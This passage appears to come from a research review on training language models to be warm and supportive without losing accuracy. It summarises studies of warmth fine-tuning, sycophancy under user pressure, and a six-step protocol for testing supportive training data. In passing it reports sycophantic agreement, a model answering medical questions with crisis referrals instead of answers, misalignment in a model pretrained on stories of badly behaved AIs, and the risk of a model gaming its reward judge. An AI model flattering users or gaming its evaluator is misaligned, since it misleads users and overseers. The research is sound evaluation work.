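Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters each on three versions of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations: the original replies, warm rewrites, and rewrites whose tone suited the subject. The table averages their results over the three models. "Honesty" is the share of cases in which a model stayed true to a correct belief under pressure, and "counselling" is a judge model's score for replies to mental health questions.

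| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Medical knowledge | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Honesty | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| Counselling | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions, rather than to warmth.

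That is a good reason to include a neutral control, but the experiment doesn't rule out harm from warmth. The neutral replies were ChatGPT's originals, while a model had rewritten the warm ones and could have improved them in other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold replies were also rewritten, which makes them a fairer comparison in that respect. The newer study's sycophancy test couldn't have shown much harm, because the models gave the independent answer only 4% to 6% of the time before any training. The study also didn't test these warm models on factual questions from sad users, where the earlier study had found some of the worst effects. The two results are consistent if unsuitable conversations lower accuracy in general and warmth lowers it further when the user is upset or mistaken.

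As a remedy, Shi and colleagues then built a smaller set of 4,803 examples covering the tested subjects. Its replies were direct for mathematics, firm for users seeking agreement, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. They compared it with a set that gave warm replies to all the same messages. Both sets eliminated most of the accuracy loss. But models trained on the uniformly warm set were less honest under pressure than those trained on the varied set, by 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek.

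The remedy also removed most of the benefit. Changes in counselling scores ranged from −0.39 to +0.14, whereas warm rewrites of the larger set had raised scores by 0.81 for Llama and 0.94 for DeepSeek. The remedy used less than a third as many examples, so adding more might improve the results. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on replies that disagree warmly, as a skilled therapist would, but neither team has tested replies from therapists.

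A team can also overcorrect for sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user presses for agreement, and scored sycophancy separately from the recognition of feelings. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4% of the relevant conversations and mishandled the user's feelings in 5.5%. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy to 7.4% but raised the mishandling of feelings to 41.8%. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, reduced sycophancy to 24.9% without increasing coldness. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

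### Consent and copyright

The most useful text about distress is often the most private. BN and colleagues generated their conversations about trauma because, they note, ethically sourced ones are scarce. They took only details such as age, gender and type of trauma from an existing dataset. Tice and colleagues used out-of-copyright novels for their rewritten fiction. Recent memoirs and novels are harder to use because publishers may demand payment, as the Norwegian publishers did. Support forums raise a problem of consent as well as copyright, because someone who describes an assault there is writing for the other members. Synthetic text avoids some of these problems, but it reproduces the habits of the model that wrote it. A team that wants to avoid the usual template for comfort may need to pay supporters to write new conversations, which is how ESConv was made.

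### Testing the data before relying on it

A small trial can show whether a set of supportive text is worth using in a full training run.

1. **Define support and choose the tests first.** The definition should settle disputed points, such as whether unrequested advice counts against a reply. The team should also set limits in advance, for example that errors on questions from sad users may rise by no more than two points.

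2. **Write a neutral control with the same pipeline.** *Constitutional adapters* (2026) offers a good model. Its researchers generated one set of text from Claude's constitution and another from an invented handbook on careful work. The handbook copies the constitution's structure and tone but has nothing about ethics, honesty or relationships. For stories about support, the control could show equally competent helpers repairing bicycles, with the same length and amount of dialogue.

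3. **Train small models on each.** Following Tice and colleagues, the team can continue pretraining an open base model on half new text and half repeated text. One version gets the supportive text, one the neutral text and one only repeated text, with several runs of each. Suppose the supportive text raises the support score by 8 points over repeated text alone and the neutral text raises it by 3. Only 5 points are then due to the supportive content. A vector for warmth could serve as a quick check between runs.

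4. **Measure accuracy and sycophancy alongside support.** Each factual question should appear alone, with a sad message, with a false belief, and with both. The number of questions matters. If models get about 20% wrong, the difference between two models on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is too large to enforce a two-point limit. With 5,000 questions it falls to 0.8. The test set should also include harmful requests and medical questions from desperate users. When Shi and colleagues added emotional messages to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

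5. **Have people judge the support.** The automatic warmth score that Ibrahim and colleagues used, which measures friendly language, picked the more empathetic of two replies only 31% of the time when Shi and colleagues compared it with human ratings. Guessing would have managed 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about 78% and 80% of the time, so model judges can extend the human ratings but shouldn't replace them.

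6. **Give every version the same post-training and repeat the tests.** The order can change. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the base model that had read about badly behaved AIs was the most misaligned of the four, but after post-training it was less misaligned than the ordinary model. A set of supportive text could likewise look excellent in a base model and make no difference to the Assistant, or the reverse.

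The second round should include long conversations, because 94% of the sycophantic failures that Pulipaka and colleagues recorded came after the first reply. The team can use their scenarios if it keeps them out of training. They warn that a model trained to score well with their judge would learn the judge's interpretation of ten rules instead of the intended behaviour. That risk applies to any judge a team uses as a reward, so the final test needs a different judge, new situations and some real people seeking help.
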